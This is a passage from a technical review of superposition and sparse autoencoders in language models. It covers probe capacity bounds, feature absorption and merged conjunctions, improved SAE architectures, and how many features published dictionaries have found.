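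Random directions can meet this requirement. Their typical overlap is about 1/√d, so halving the overlap takes four times as many dimensions, which explains the k². There are about m²/2 pairs of directions, and the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). Because this chance falls exponentially as d grows, d only needs to grow with the logarithm of m to offset the growing number of pairs.

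#### Why better directions don't help much

Garg and colleagues also prove that no choice of directions and probes can do much better. Any choice needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions. Showing that some directions must overlap is not enough, because a probe can differ from its feature's direction. For example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" can overlap without any interference if the "cat" probe is perpendicular to the "happy" direction and vice versa. The proof therefore looks at the table of all m² products qᵢ·aⱼ, which shows how strongly each probe responds to each feature:

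1. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to detect its own feature. The table's rank is at most d, because every response passes through only d numbers. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon implies that if d is too small, such a table must have a large entry off the diagonal.
2. The same is true of the smaller table for any group of m/(4k + 1) features. With a million features and k = 20, every group of about 12,300 features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
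3. If every group of that size contains an interfering pair, there must be many such pairs in total, by Turán's theorem on networks of points and lines. Some probe must therefore respond too strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of these responses have the same sign. When those k features are active together at full strength, their interference adds up to more than ε, so the probe fails.

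The bound also holds for yes-or-no features when a bias and a ReLU follow each probe, because the bias and ReLU can't separate inputs that the probe's weighted sum doesn't already separate.

#### An example with the constants left out

The two expressions grow differently. With natural logarithms and all constants dropped, they give:

| Active features (k) | Total features (m) | k·log(m/k) | k²·log m |
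|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 216 | 5,500 |
| 40 | 1 million | 405 | 22,100 |
| 20 | 1 trillion | 493 | 11,100 |

The requirement for linear probes depends much more on the number of active features than on the total number of features. Doubling the active count quadruples the requirement, while a millionfold increase in the total only doubles it.

These numbers show scaling, not the capacity of a real layer. If we include the constants from the proof, set the error limit to 0.5, and require a 99% chance that the random directions work, the first row needs about 103,000 dimensions for linear probes instead of 5,500.

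### Every combination or most combinations?

The k² bound guarantees that the probes work for every possible set of k features, including the one whose interference adds up in the worst way. Typical sets are easier, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. The total interference is then about √(k/d) instead of k/√d. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that if the directions are random and the set of active features is chosen independently of them, it is enough to have

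d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and there is no other noise. For 20 active features out of a million, with the same error limit and a 99% chance of success, this gives about 3,100 dimensions, a thirty-third of the number above.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same gap for the toy model's decoder with yes-or-no features. For suitable directions and random inputs, the decoder can identify the active features when there are up to the order of d/log m of them. For random directions, their proof that it works for every input covers only up to the order of √(d/log m) active features.

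The guarantee that matters depends on which combinations of features occur. Vompa notes that features that often appear together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions and so reinforce each other's readings. But a model also has to handle "Christmas in July". Directions that suit only the usual combinations become less reliable as features combine more freely.

### The width at which every feature gets a direction

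Training may leave some features out even if all of them would fit. *Emergent phases of superposition* studies this in the toy model, with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, 50 of them active on average. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions with length close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width increased, more features were represented, until all of them were.

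The critical width for this is on the order of k·log(m/k), where k is the average number of active features. We can derive it by comparing two errors. Leaving a feature out adds an error proportional to its frequency, p, whatever the width d. Representing it adds an interference error proportional to p·(k/d)·log(m/k), which falls as d grows. The two errors become comparable when d is about k·log(m/k), or 265 in this experiment if we drop the constant.

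This matches the compressed-sensing expression even though the toy model uses a simple ReLU readout. The readout only has to keep the average error low, so it can fail on unlucky combinations of features. *Emergent phases of superposition* also reports that uneven frequencies raise the critical width, because the network represents the rarest features last. Many properties of text are very rare, so a language model may leave out many of the rare ones even if it represents the common ones well.

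Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to copy a larger one, provides some evidence for this. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) used SAE statistics for the larger model, plus a baseline error that doesn't depend on width, to predict the error that remains when the student is too narrow. Their formula explained 99.3% of the variance on Pythia-410M. Coarse concepts survived in the students, and the remaining error came from the combined loss of many fine-grained features. The close fit supports the idea of a critical width, but it doesn't establish how many features the larger model has, because the statistics come from an SAE.

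### Computing takes more room than storing

A layer has to preserve its input features and also compute new ones, such as the conjunction "in English and about physics". Garg and colleagues point out that even if a layer stores exponentially many readable features, the next layer has only one probe per neuron, so it can't read them all separately.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit for networks that compute a list of c conjunctions, each of two input features. They require a single architecture that can compute any such list given suitable weights, so the weights must encode which list it is. The outputs alone can be arranged in c! ways, so this takes at least on the order of c·log c bits. A layer with d neurons and d inputs has d² weights. If each weight stores a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of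 layers, c can be at most on the order of d²/log d.

For 4,000 neurons, this expression is about 1.9 million, again ignoring constants. That is many more conjunctions than neurons, but far fewer than the exponential number of features that the same layer could store. The limit holds even if the network is allowed some errors.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit and makes no errors, using on the order of √c·log c neurons. One technique is to send each input to shared groups of neurons assigned to particular outputs. But the construction assumes at most two input features are active. According to Shi and colleagues, extending it to k active features multiplies the required network size by a factor that includes k·2^k, which is about 21 million for k = 20.

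The limit applies to an architecture that must handle every possible list, so a network built for one fixed list can do better. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a one-layer network that approximately computes the conjunctions of all pairs of m features with about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, that would be 100 neurons for 499,500 conjunctions. But the ignored factors can be very large. For a related construction, Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion with a million features.

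*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more precise numbers for a simpler task, reading every pairwise conjunction of features from an activation vector with a single threshold unit for each. It calculates how many dimensions the vector needs, assuming random directions and random inputs. When the number of active features, k, is very small compared with the total, m, the answer is between 2 and 16 times k·log m, depending on how errors are counted and thresholds are set. For 20 active features out of a million, the full formulas give about 3,200 to 5,400 dimensions. These figures cover only the stored vector and exclude the 500 billion output units needed, one for each conjunction.

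### Does training use this capacity?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Under squared error, the network learned half the features perfectly and ignored the other half. Under the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. The fourth power penalizes a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, so it favors sharing neurons among features. Whether the trained network uses its extra capacity can thus depend on the loss.

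Evidence that a network computes in superposition can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Braun and colleagues on a similar task, in which a network with 50 neurons did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the task's target outputs accidentally mixed the features. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

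Hänni and colleagues proved that even a network with random weights can make all pairwise conjunctions readable. A probe for "in English and about physics" could therefore succeed even if training never produced such a feature and no later layer uses it. The bounds allow millions of features in a layer with a few thousand dimensions, but they would allow just as many in Bushnaq's drawing network, which computes with only fifty variables.

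## What does a sparse autoencoder learn when the network combines variables?

An SAE can describe a red triangle with one latent for "red" and another for "triangle", or with a single latent for "red triangle". Its training loss favors the single latent, even if the network stores color and shape separately. Trained SAEs therefore tend to contain conjunctions that the network may not use. Some of their latents for single properties are also inactive in cases they seem to cover. The extent of both effects depends on the size of the dictionary and on how often the properties occur without each other.

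### The cost of a red triangle

Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" along perpendicular directions r and t, each of length 1. For a red triangle, both features have a value of 1, so the activation vector is r + t. An SAE can reconstruct this vector exactly in two ways:

| Latents | Values | L1 penalty | Active count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" (r) and "triangle" (t) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
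| "red triangle" ((r + t)/√2) | √2 | about 1.41 | 1 |

The √2 appears because r + t has length √2, while dictionary directions must have length 1. Merging gives a smaller L1 penalty for any two positive values a and b, since √(a² + b²) is always less than a + b. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) shows that TopK training also favors merging, because using one latent instead of two leaves another free to describe something else in the input.

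One merged latent is exact only if the two features keep the same proportions. If "triangle" drops to 0.5 while "red" stays at 1, the merged latent leaves a squared error of at least 0.125. A large SAE can reduce this error by adding more latents for the same pair, each for a different proportion, as Till (2024) points out in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*

### When a small dictionary favors single properties

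An SAE needs more latents to represent conjunctions than single properties. Four colours and four shapes have 16 combinations, which an SAE can describe exactly with eight latents, one for each colour and shape. Eight conjunctions would cover only half the combinations exactly, so a dictionary of that size does better with single properties. With 16 latents, the SAE can have a conjunction for every combination, and the sparsity penalty is 1.41 per input instead of 2. With between eight and 16 latents, it can keep the eight single properties and add conjunctions for the most common pairs.

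An SAE with too few latents doesn't always learn single properties, though. Till considers an SAE with three latents for three features, two of which are common and often occur together. The SAE could use one latent for each feature, or it could use the three latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", and ignore the third feature.

Suppose each feature has a value of 1 when present and the L1 penalty has a weight of 0.1. Merging then lowers the loss by about 0.059 each time the pair occurs. Ignoring the third feature raises the loss by 0.9 each time it occurs, because the squared error rises by 1 and the penalty falls by 0.1. If the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the third feature, the total loss is therefore lower when the autoencoder learns the conjunction of the two common features in place of the rare one.

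Till applies this to the hundreds of latents that Bricken and colleagues found for the word "the" in different contexts, which they suggested summarize even finer features in the network. On Till's account, the network may have one feature for "the" and separate features for contexts such as mathematical prose, and the SAE merges the word and a context into a single latent. Under either account, a larger dictionary should contain more specific latents, so finding them doesn't show which account is right.

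### An experiment with colours and shapes

In 2024, researchers tested the argument on a toy network whose features they knew. They used the design of Elhage and colleagues, with four features in two dimensions. Two features stood for colours and two for shapes. Every input had exactly one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally common.

The network placed the two colours in opposite directions on one line and the two shapes in opposite directions on a perpendicular line. Each combination therefore lay between a colour and a shape, at about 45 degrees to both. The researchers then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activation vectors:

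- When the colour and the shape always had equal strength, the SAEs strongly preferred combinations. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one learned even a single direction for a colour or shape.
- When the strengths varied independently, almost all the SAEs learned clean combinations. A few learned single properties, but other runs with the same settings learned combinations and reached a lower loss.
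- When three-quarters of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape, more SAEs learned the single properties. Many still did not, and no choice of learning rate or penalty weight reliably fixed this.

Commenters objected that the first two datasets don't determine the original directions. If "red" never occurs without a shape, the same activation vectors could have come from features along the diagonals, so an SAE that learns the diagonals has described its data correctly. One of the researchers accepted this for the equal-strength data, where every point lies on a diagonal.

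The objection also applies to the second dataset, although merging doesn't lower the active count there. A point in the plane usually needs two latents, whether the latents lie along the original lines or the diagonals. But if the strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the L1 penalty averages 1 for the original lines and 0.94 for the diagonals, which is enough to favor the diagonals.

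The third dataset does determine the original directions, because colours and shapes often occur alone. For an SAE with four latents, the average L1 penalty is about 0.63 if the latents represent single properties and 0.77 if they represent combinations. SAEs that still learned combinations had therefore probably converged to a solution with a higher loss than the best one. This is a different problem from a loss that favours combinations, and it may be worse in such a tiny network than in a large one.

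### Splitting and absorption

Colours and shapes combine freely, but many properties are nested. Every text about algebra is also about mathematics, and the word "short" always starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied how SAEs represent nested properties, using the first letters of words in Gemma 2 2B.

One outcome is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a general one. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, "starts with L" split into one latent for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. This is fairly harmless because a researcher who finds both latents can combine them to recover the general property.

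Feature absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a general latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", but on the word "short" it was inactive and a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to the direction for "starts with S" as the general latent's was, but its value was about five times as high, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Switching off the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the word's first letter, but switching it off had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues had removed the S direction from it. The "short" latent was therefore carrying the information that the word starts with S, in place of the general latent.

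#### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short". They are perpendicular and have length 1, and "short" never occurs without "starts with S". A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The two latents have these encoder weights and decoder directions:

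w₁ = f₁ − δ·f₂ and v₁ = f₁

w₂ = f₂ and v₂ = f₂ + δ·f₁

1. For another word that starts with S, such as "sun", the activation vector is f₁. The latents have values of 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is f₁.
2. For "short", the vector is f₁ + f₂. The first latent has the value (f₁ − δ·f₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ, and the second has the value 1.
3. The reconstruction of "short" is (1 − δ)·f₁ + (f₂ + δ·f₁) = f₁ + f₂. It is exact for every δ.
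4. The L1 penalty is 1 for "sun" and 2 − δ for "short". Increasing δ therefore lowers the average penalty without adding any error.

The penalty is lowest at δ = 1, when the general latent is completely inactive on "short". The proof lets v₂ become longer than 1, which most SAEs don't allow, but the conclusion also holds if its length is fixed at 1. The penalty for "short" is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, the same drop as for the red triangle.

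The two cases differ in how many latents they need. "Red" and "triangle" need three latents if only one can be active at a time: "only red", "only triangle" and "both". "Starts with S" and "short" need two, because "short" never occurs alone. Once an SAE has a latent for "short", absorption lowers the penalty without requiring another latent.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy experiment by training an SAE with four latents on four features with perpendicular directions. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, its latent absorbed the common feature, while the two independent features were unaffected.

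Absorption can also occur when the nesting is imperfect. In a version where the rarer feature occurred with the common one 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, the activation of the common feature's latent fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly replaces them.

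The same could happen to a latent for "is in English". A word like "although" occurs almost only in English text, so a latent for the word could also encode the language, leaving the English latent inactive on that word. If so, counting how often the English latent is active would underestimate how often the network represents the language.

### Copies created by binding

Some surplus latents may come from the network itself. Adding the directions for "duck" and "capybara" doesn't record which animal is sitting on the other. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a way for a network to keep track of this. It represents the upper animal by x and the lower one by y, and stores

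x + A·y

where A is a fixed matrix that turns every direction into a new one. If v is the direction for "duck", a duck on top contributes v and a duck underneath contributes A·v. For a random A in a space with many dimensions, these two directions are almost perpendicular.

An SAE trained on such vectors would probably learn a separate latent for each animal in each position. With m animals and two positions, it would have 2m latents, although the network distinguishes only m kinds of animal. With three positions, it would have 3m. Wattenberg and Viégas call this feature multiplicity. It adds far fewer latents than conjunctions would. A thousand animals in two positions give 2,000 latents, whereas a separate latent for every ordered pair would require a million.

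These copies also differ from "red triangle" because the network has a direction for each of them. They are surplus only if we want to count concepts rather than directions. Treating them as unrelated could still mislead someone trying to control the model. Suppose a layer adds transformed information about the previous token to the current one. A probe for toxic text might then find v, A·v or a mixture, depending on which tokens it was trained on. Removing the direction it found could leave the other in place.

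Wattenberg and Viégas leave open whether real networks do this. They think it is plausible because a language model's attention layers move information between tokens in a similar way.

### Combinations missing from the training data

If an SAE has separate latents for colour and shape, it should be able to describe a red star even if its training data contained none. Barin-Pacela and colleagues included SAEs in the experiment that tested linear probes on held-out combinations. The SAEs had to learn their directions from the data. In a small version with three features, the training data paired the first feature with the second and the second with the third, and the test data paired the first with the third.

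Classifiers that used the true directions to search for the best sparse description of each input were about 97% accurate on the new combinations, whether the data had 50 features or 10,000. But classifiers trained on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over linear probes on the activation vectors at any size, and more training data did not close the gap.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoders or the dictionaries caused the poor recovery by keeping the SAEs' dictionaries and replacing the encoders with the same kind of search. Recovery barely improved, because the directions in the dictionaries were wrong. The SAEs may have merged directions, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

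An older method, which alternates between searching for sparse descriptions and adjusting the directions, did better on data with up to 500 features. It classified 92% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 83% for linear probes. With thousands of features, it too failed to find the right directions. So generalizing to new combinations seems to depend on finding good directions, which is hard with a large dictionary.

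On Gemma 2 2B, this older method averaged 95.8% accuracy on eight text-classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for probes on the activation vectors. These tasks did not hold out any combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that holds out combinations in natural text, so the failure on new combinations is well established only for artificial data.

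### Does "yellow" add to "shovel"?

A related test uses properties that occur together in ordinary phrases. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so an SAE that describes inputs by single properties should keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) first checked that SAEs can behave this way. On artificial data with 70 features, a sufficiently wide SAE used latents for two features together that closely matched those it used for each feature alone.

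They then placed 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five adjectives before each noun. They compared the latents active on the noun itself, mainly in Gemma 3 270M. Typically, 20–60% of the latents active on the bare noun became inactive once adjectives were added, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

Absorption could explain some of this, if a latent for a narrower kind of object replaces the general one. But Bolik and colleagues saw similar trends in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, so some of the information may have been present before it disappeared from the noun's latents. About 80% of these latents were just below or near their threshold on the noun, and few were strongly suppressed.

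This is good evidence against treating the active latents as a list of the object's properties, but weaker evidence that the SAE has merged properties. The measure counts a latent as completely lost even if it only drops from a small value to zero. Some latents should also disappear, since a latent for "first word after the article" would correctly be inactive on "shovel" in "a yellow shovel". And the network itself may represent a shovel differently when an adjective comes before it.

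### Changing the SAE

Most attempts to prevent merging add a cost for latents that overlap, or organize the dictionary so that general latents have to stay active.

#### Penalties on overlapping latents

Till proposed penalizing directions that are not perpendicular. This would discourage learning "red triangle" alongside "red", since their cosine similarity is 0.71, but not "triangle", whose similarity to "red" is 0. In a quick test on a one-layer model, a commenter found that such a penalty slightly lowered the reconstruction score, from 0.846 to 0.828, and slightly raised the active count, from about 17 to 18. The test did not check whether the new directions were closer to the network's features.

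Two versions of the penalty failed in the experiment with colours and shapes. The diagonals are as perpendicular to one another as the original directions are, so the penalty doesn't favour the original directions. In a real network, it could also push apart features that the network stores along similar directions.

Jin and colleagues add a penalty that also depends on how latents are used across a whole batch of inputs. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar direction and add

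ρ²·(‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that similarity is negative. ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared values over the batch.

Suppose 25 inputs in a batch start with S, and five of those are the word "short". The two kinds of penalty then rank the solutions differently:

| | L1 penalty | ‖Z₁‖ + ‖Z₂‖ | ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 30 | 7.24 | 0 |
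| Full absorption | 27.07 | 7.63 | 0.5 |

Unlike the L1 penalty, the new penalty is lower with separate latents than with absorption. The factor ρ² matters because the sum of the two norms alone would be lowest, at about 7.07, with partial absorption. Jin and colleagues prove that this sum discourages absorption only under a condition that held for 88% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

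On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, the penalty reduced splitting and absorption compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It did not worsen reconstruction at the chosen weight, but doubling that weight began to. Jin and colleagues also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

#### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each nested inside the next. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation vector on its own (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). The smaller dictionaries have few latents, which favors latents for single properties over latents for combinations. The smallest dictionary has too few to represent every coloured shape separately, and if it has no latent for the word "short", its "starts with S" latent has to be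 active on that word.

In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs had less splitting and absorption than SAEs trained with the batch penalty, but they were the only design that noticeably worsened the language model's predictions when their reconstructions replaced its activation vectors. Later latents can still be conjunctions, because only the smaller dictionaries are short of latents. Martin-Linares and Ling add that latents can still be redundant and vary between training runs, and that the extra reconstructions take more computation.

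#### Matching-pursuit SAEs

An ordinary encoder calculates all its latents in one step. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older method that builds a description one latent at a time:

1. Start with the activation vector, minus the bias, as the remainder.
2. Choose the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the remainder.
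3. Use this dot product as the latent's value, and subtract its contribution from the remainder.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until the remainder is small enough.

Each step removes what the chosen direction can explain, so the next choice depends on what is left. The error never rises, and researchers can change the number of active latents without retraining.

Costa and colleagues tested the method on 20 artificial concepts: 11 general ones and nine narrower ones, with three narrower concepts under each of three general ones. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged the narrower concepts with the general ones. A Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels apart but made the directions of narrower concepts under the same general concept too different. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered the relations within and between levels, as long as concepts on the same level were not too similar.

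The results were worse on a real language model. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 small. The matching-pursuit SAE gave the most accurate reconstructions, but it had more splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE, and its latents were harder to interpret.

A likely reason is that matching pursuit doesn't discourage merged directions. If the dictionary contains "red triangle", its dot product with a red triangle is 1.41, compared with 1 for "red", so the encoder chooses the conjunction first and leaves no residual. The method makes better use of a good dictionary, but its training can still reward conjunctions.

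#### Tree-structured SAEs

Cao and colleagues instead assign latents to parents and allow a latent to be active only if its parent is active. If "short" were a child of "starts with S", then "starts with S" could no longer be inactive when "short" was active. The loss also trains the general latents to reconstruct the activation vector as well as they can on their own, before the narrower ones add detail. During training, the method moves unused children to parents that are often active or leave large errors.

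The second requirement matters because two latents can be active together without being related. In one case, a latent for times such as "weekdays" and "morning" was weakly active whenever another latent responded to "Republican" or "Democrat". A test based only on activity would count the political latent as a special case of the time latent.

On GPT-2 small, the tree SAEs had about as little splitting and absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activation vectors more accurately. They merged features slightly more than Matryoshka SAEs did, judging by the similarity of their directions. The main drawback was that many latents were never active, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

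That tree structure suits nested properties better than variables that combine freely. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, as expected for mutually exclusive values such as English and French. But a latent for "red triangle" would need both "red" and "triangle" as parents, and the tree allows only one.

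## How many features have been found, and does the count settle?

The largest dictionaries of 2024 had millions of latents for a single layer, and Anthropic's researchers thought these dictionaries were still missing most of the layer's features. When researchers compare dictionaries of different sizes on a language model, the number of features found keeps rising with size. Larger dictionaries include rarer concepts, but some of their latents redescribe what smaller dictionaries already covered, so the number of latents is a poor measure of how many features the network has.

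### The dictionaries of 2024

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. OpenAI's researchers trained one on a late layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, as they describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Many of the latents in the larger Anthropic dictionaries were dead, meaning that they were not active once in a sample of 10 million tokens:

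| Model | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary had more live latents than Anthropic's, although Anthropic's had twice as many latents in total. OpenAI's researchers kept most latents alive by setting each latent's encoder weights equal to its direction at the start of training, and by training dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones left. The test for dead latents would also usually count a latent as dead if its concept occurred only once in a hundred million tokens, even if the latent worked perfectly.

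Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's layers. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* guesses about 12,000 dimensions. If that is right, the largest dictionary had about 2,800 latents per dimension, or about 1,000 counting only live ones. Anthropic's previous study mostly used eight latents per dimension.

Neither dictionary was complete. Anthropic's SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. When OpenAI's researchers replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with their SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth as much computation.

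### London boroughs and rare concepts

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues checked whether their largest dictionary had a latent for each borough. They gave the model a prompt that mentioned the borough, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had the model write an explanation of each from sample texts. A person then judged whether any explanation gave the borough as the most important part. The team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

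Templeton and colleagues took this as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found. They had no estimate of the total, but thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short. They wrote that finding all the features in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training the model.

The model may not have a separate feature for each missing borough. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can represent New York City by combining one feature for large cities that are not capitals with another for places in New York State. A borough could likewise be a combination of broader features, in which case no dictionary needs a latent for it. The test would also miss a borough latent if it were only the sixth most active.

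Whether a concept had its own latent depended strongly on how often it came up. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below

1 / (number of live latents)

For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

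We would expect this if an SAE covers the most common concepts first. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the item of rank r is about 1/r times as common as the most common one, so a dictionary that covers the n most common items reaches down to frequencies on the order of 1/n. Templeton and colleagues mention this explanation as speculation. They also can't tell whether the relevant frequency is the one in the SAE's training data or in the model's, because the two datasets were very similar.

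If the rule continues to hold, a longer list will always include rarer concepts, and the count will settle only when the concepts left to find are ones the model never learned. The training data has to grow with the list, since each concept presumably has to appear some minimum number of times for an SAE to learn it. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* that it collected 3 billion activation vectors overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large Chinese model. A concept that occurs once in a billion vectors would appear in about three of them.

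### Dictionary sizes since 2024

Later studies have often used smaller dictionaries. OpenAI's 2025 dictionary for GPT-4o, for example, had 2.1 million latents. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post from Goodfire, describes how to fit an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on one graphics processor by storing most of the numbers at lower precision. That matches the size of the smallest of Anthropic's three dictionaries at a far lower cost. Its experiments used two models with only 2 to 3 billion parameters.

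*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used about 16,000 latents for each of a Gemma model's 26 layers, 425,984 in all. Totals like this can't be compared with the count for a single layer, because each layer passes most of its information to the next. A feature that persists through ten layers may have a latent in each and be counted ten times.

### Do larger dictionaries extend smaller ones or refine them?

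A larger SAE dictionary can add latents for rarer things, and it can also split a smaller dictionary's latents into narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues saw both. A single San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes, while the smallest had no nearby latents that seemed related.

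Leask and colleagues studied this systematically using a method they call stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had.

A simple case shows when each happens. Suppose the activation vector is v, a unit vector whose direction the larger SAE has learned. The closest latent in the smaller SAE has the direction u, with a cosine similarity of s to v. Its best reconstruction of v is s·u, with a squared error of 1 − s². If we add the larger SAE's latent with a value of 1, the reconstruction becomes v + s·u and the squared error becomes s². Adding the latent therefore helps if s² is below one half, or s is below about 0.71. This is close to the threshold of 0.7 that Leask and colleagues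 chose by experiment for GPT-2. They chose 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so the simple case leaves something out.

Leask and colleagues had to swap latents above the threshold instead of adding them. They grouped each one with the latents it resembled in the smaller SAE, removed the group's old latents, and inserted the new ones. By adding and swapping latents, they turned an SAE with 768 latents into one with 12,288 in four stages. At each stage, the additions raised the number of active latents, the swaps lowered it on average, and both reduced the error on average.

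Some of the latents swapped in from the larger SAE resembled several latents of the smaller one, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them. In another experiment, the latent for Einstein broke down into simpler parts, which also suggests that latents get combined. So a larger SAE adds latents, splits some of the old ones and merges others.

Leask and colleagues conclude that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a "canonical" list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They are unsure whether such a list exists, and advise researchers to try several SAE sizes and keep whichever suits the task.

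### Does the error level off?

If a layer had a definite list of features, the reconstruction error might stop falling, or at least fall more slowly, once the dictionary was large enough to hold them all. The OpenAI researchers' formula for GPT-4 has no point where this happens. With 32 active latents, it gives an error of 36% of the variance for a million latents, 30% for 16 million and 25% for a billion. A billion latents is far more than any SAE they trained had.

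The formula does include a floor, of about 20% for 32 active latents. They added it because it made the fit much better, and they suggest that the activation vectors may contain another kind of structure, or noise. But the floor can't be a true limit because, as they note, an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every vector perfectly, with a separate latent for each possible vector and only one active at a time. They call that solution "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

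Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raised the same issue in 2024. He suggested that if a set of true features existed, the scaling graphs should perhaps show an abrupt change when an SAE became wide enough to find them. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

A year later, Bereska and colleagues reported a toy model in which the count does level off. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three tasks, each of which was to tell whether four particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Tasks this small can have only a limited number of meaningful features. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents and calculated the number of effective features, the measure that weights each latent by its share of the total activation.

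The result depended on the sparsity penalty. With a weight of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, the count kept growing over the whole range of dictionary sizes, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to the SAE splitting single features into smaller and smaller pieces. A weight of 10 suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, where a finer ruler gives a greater length.

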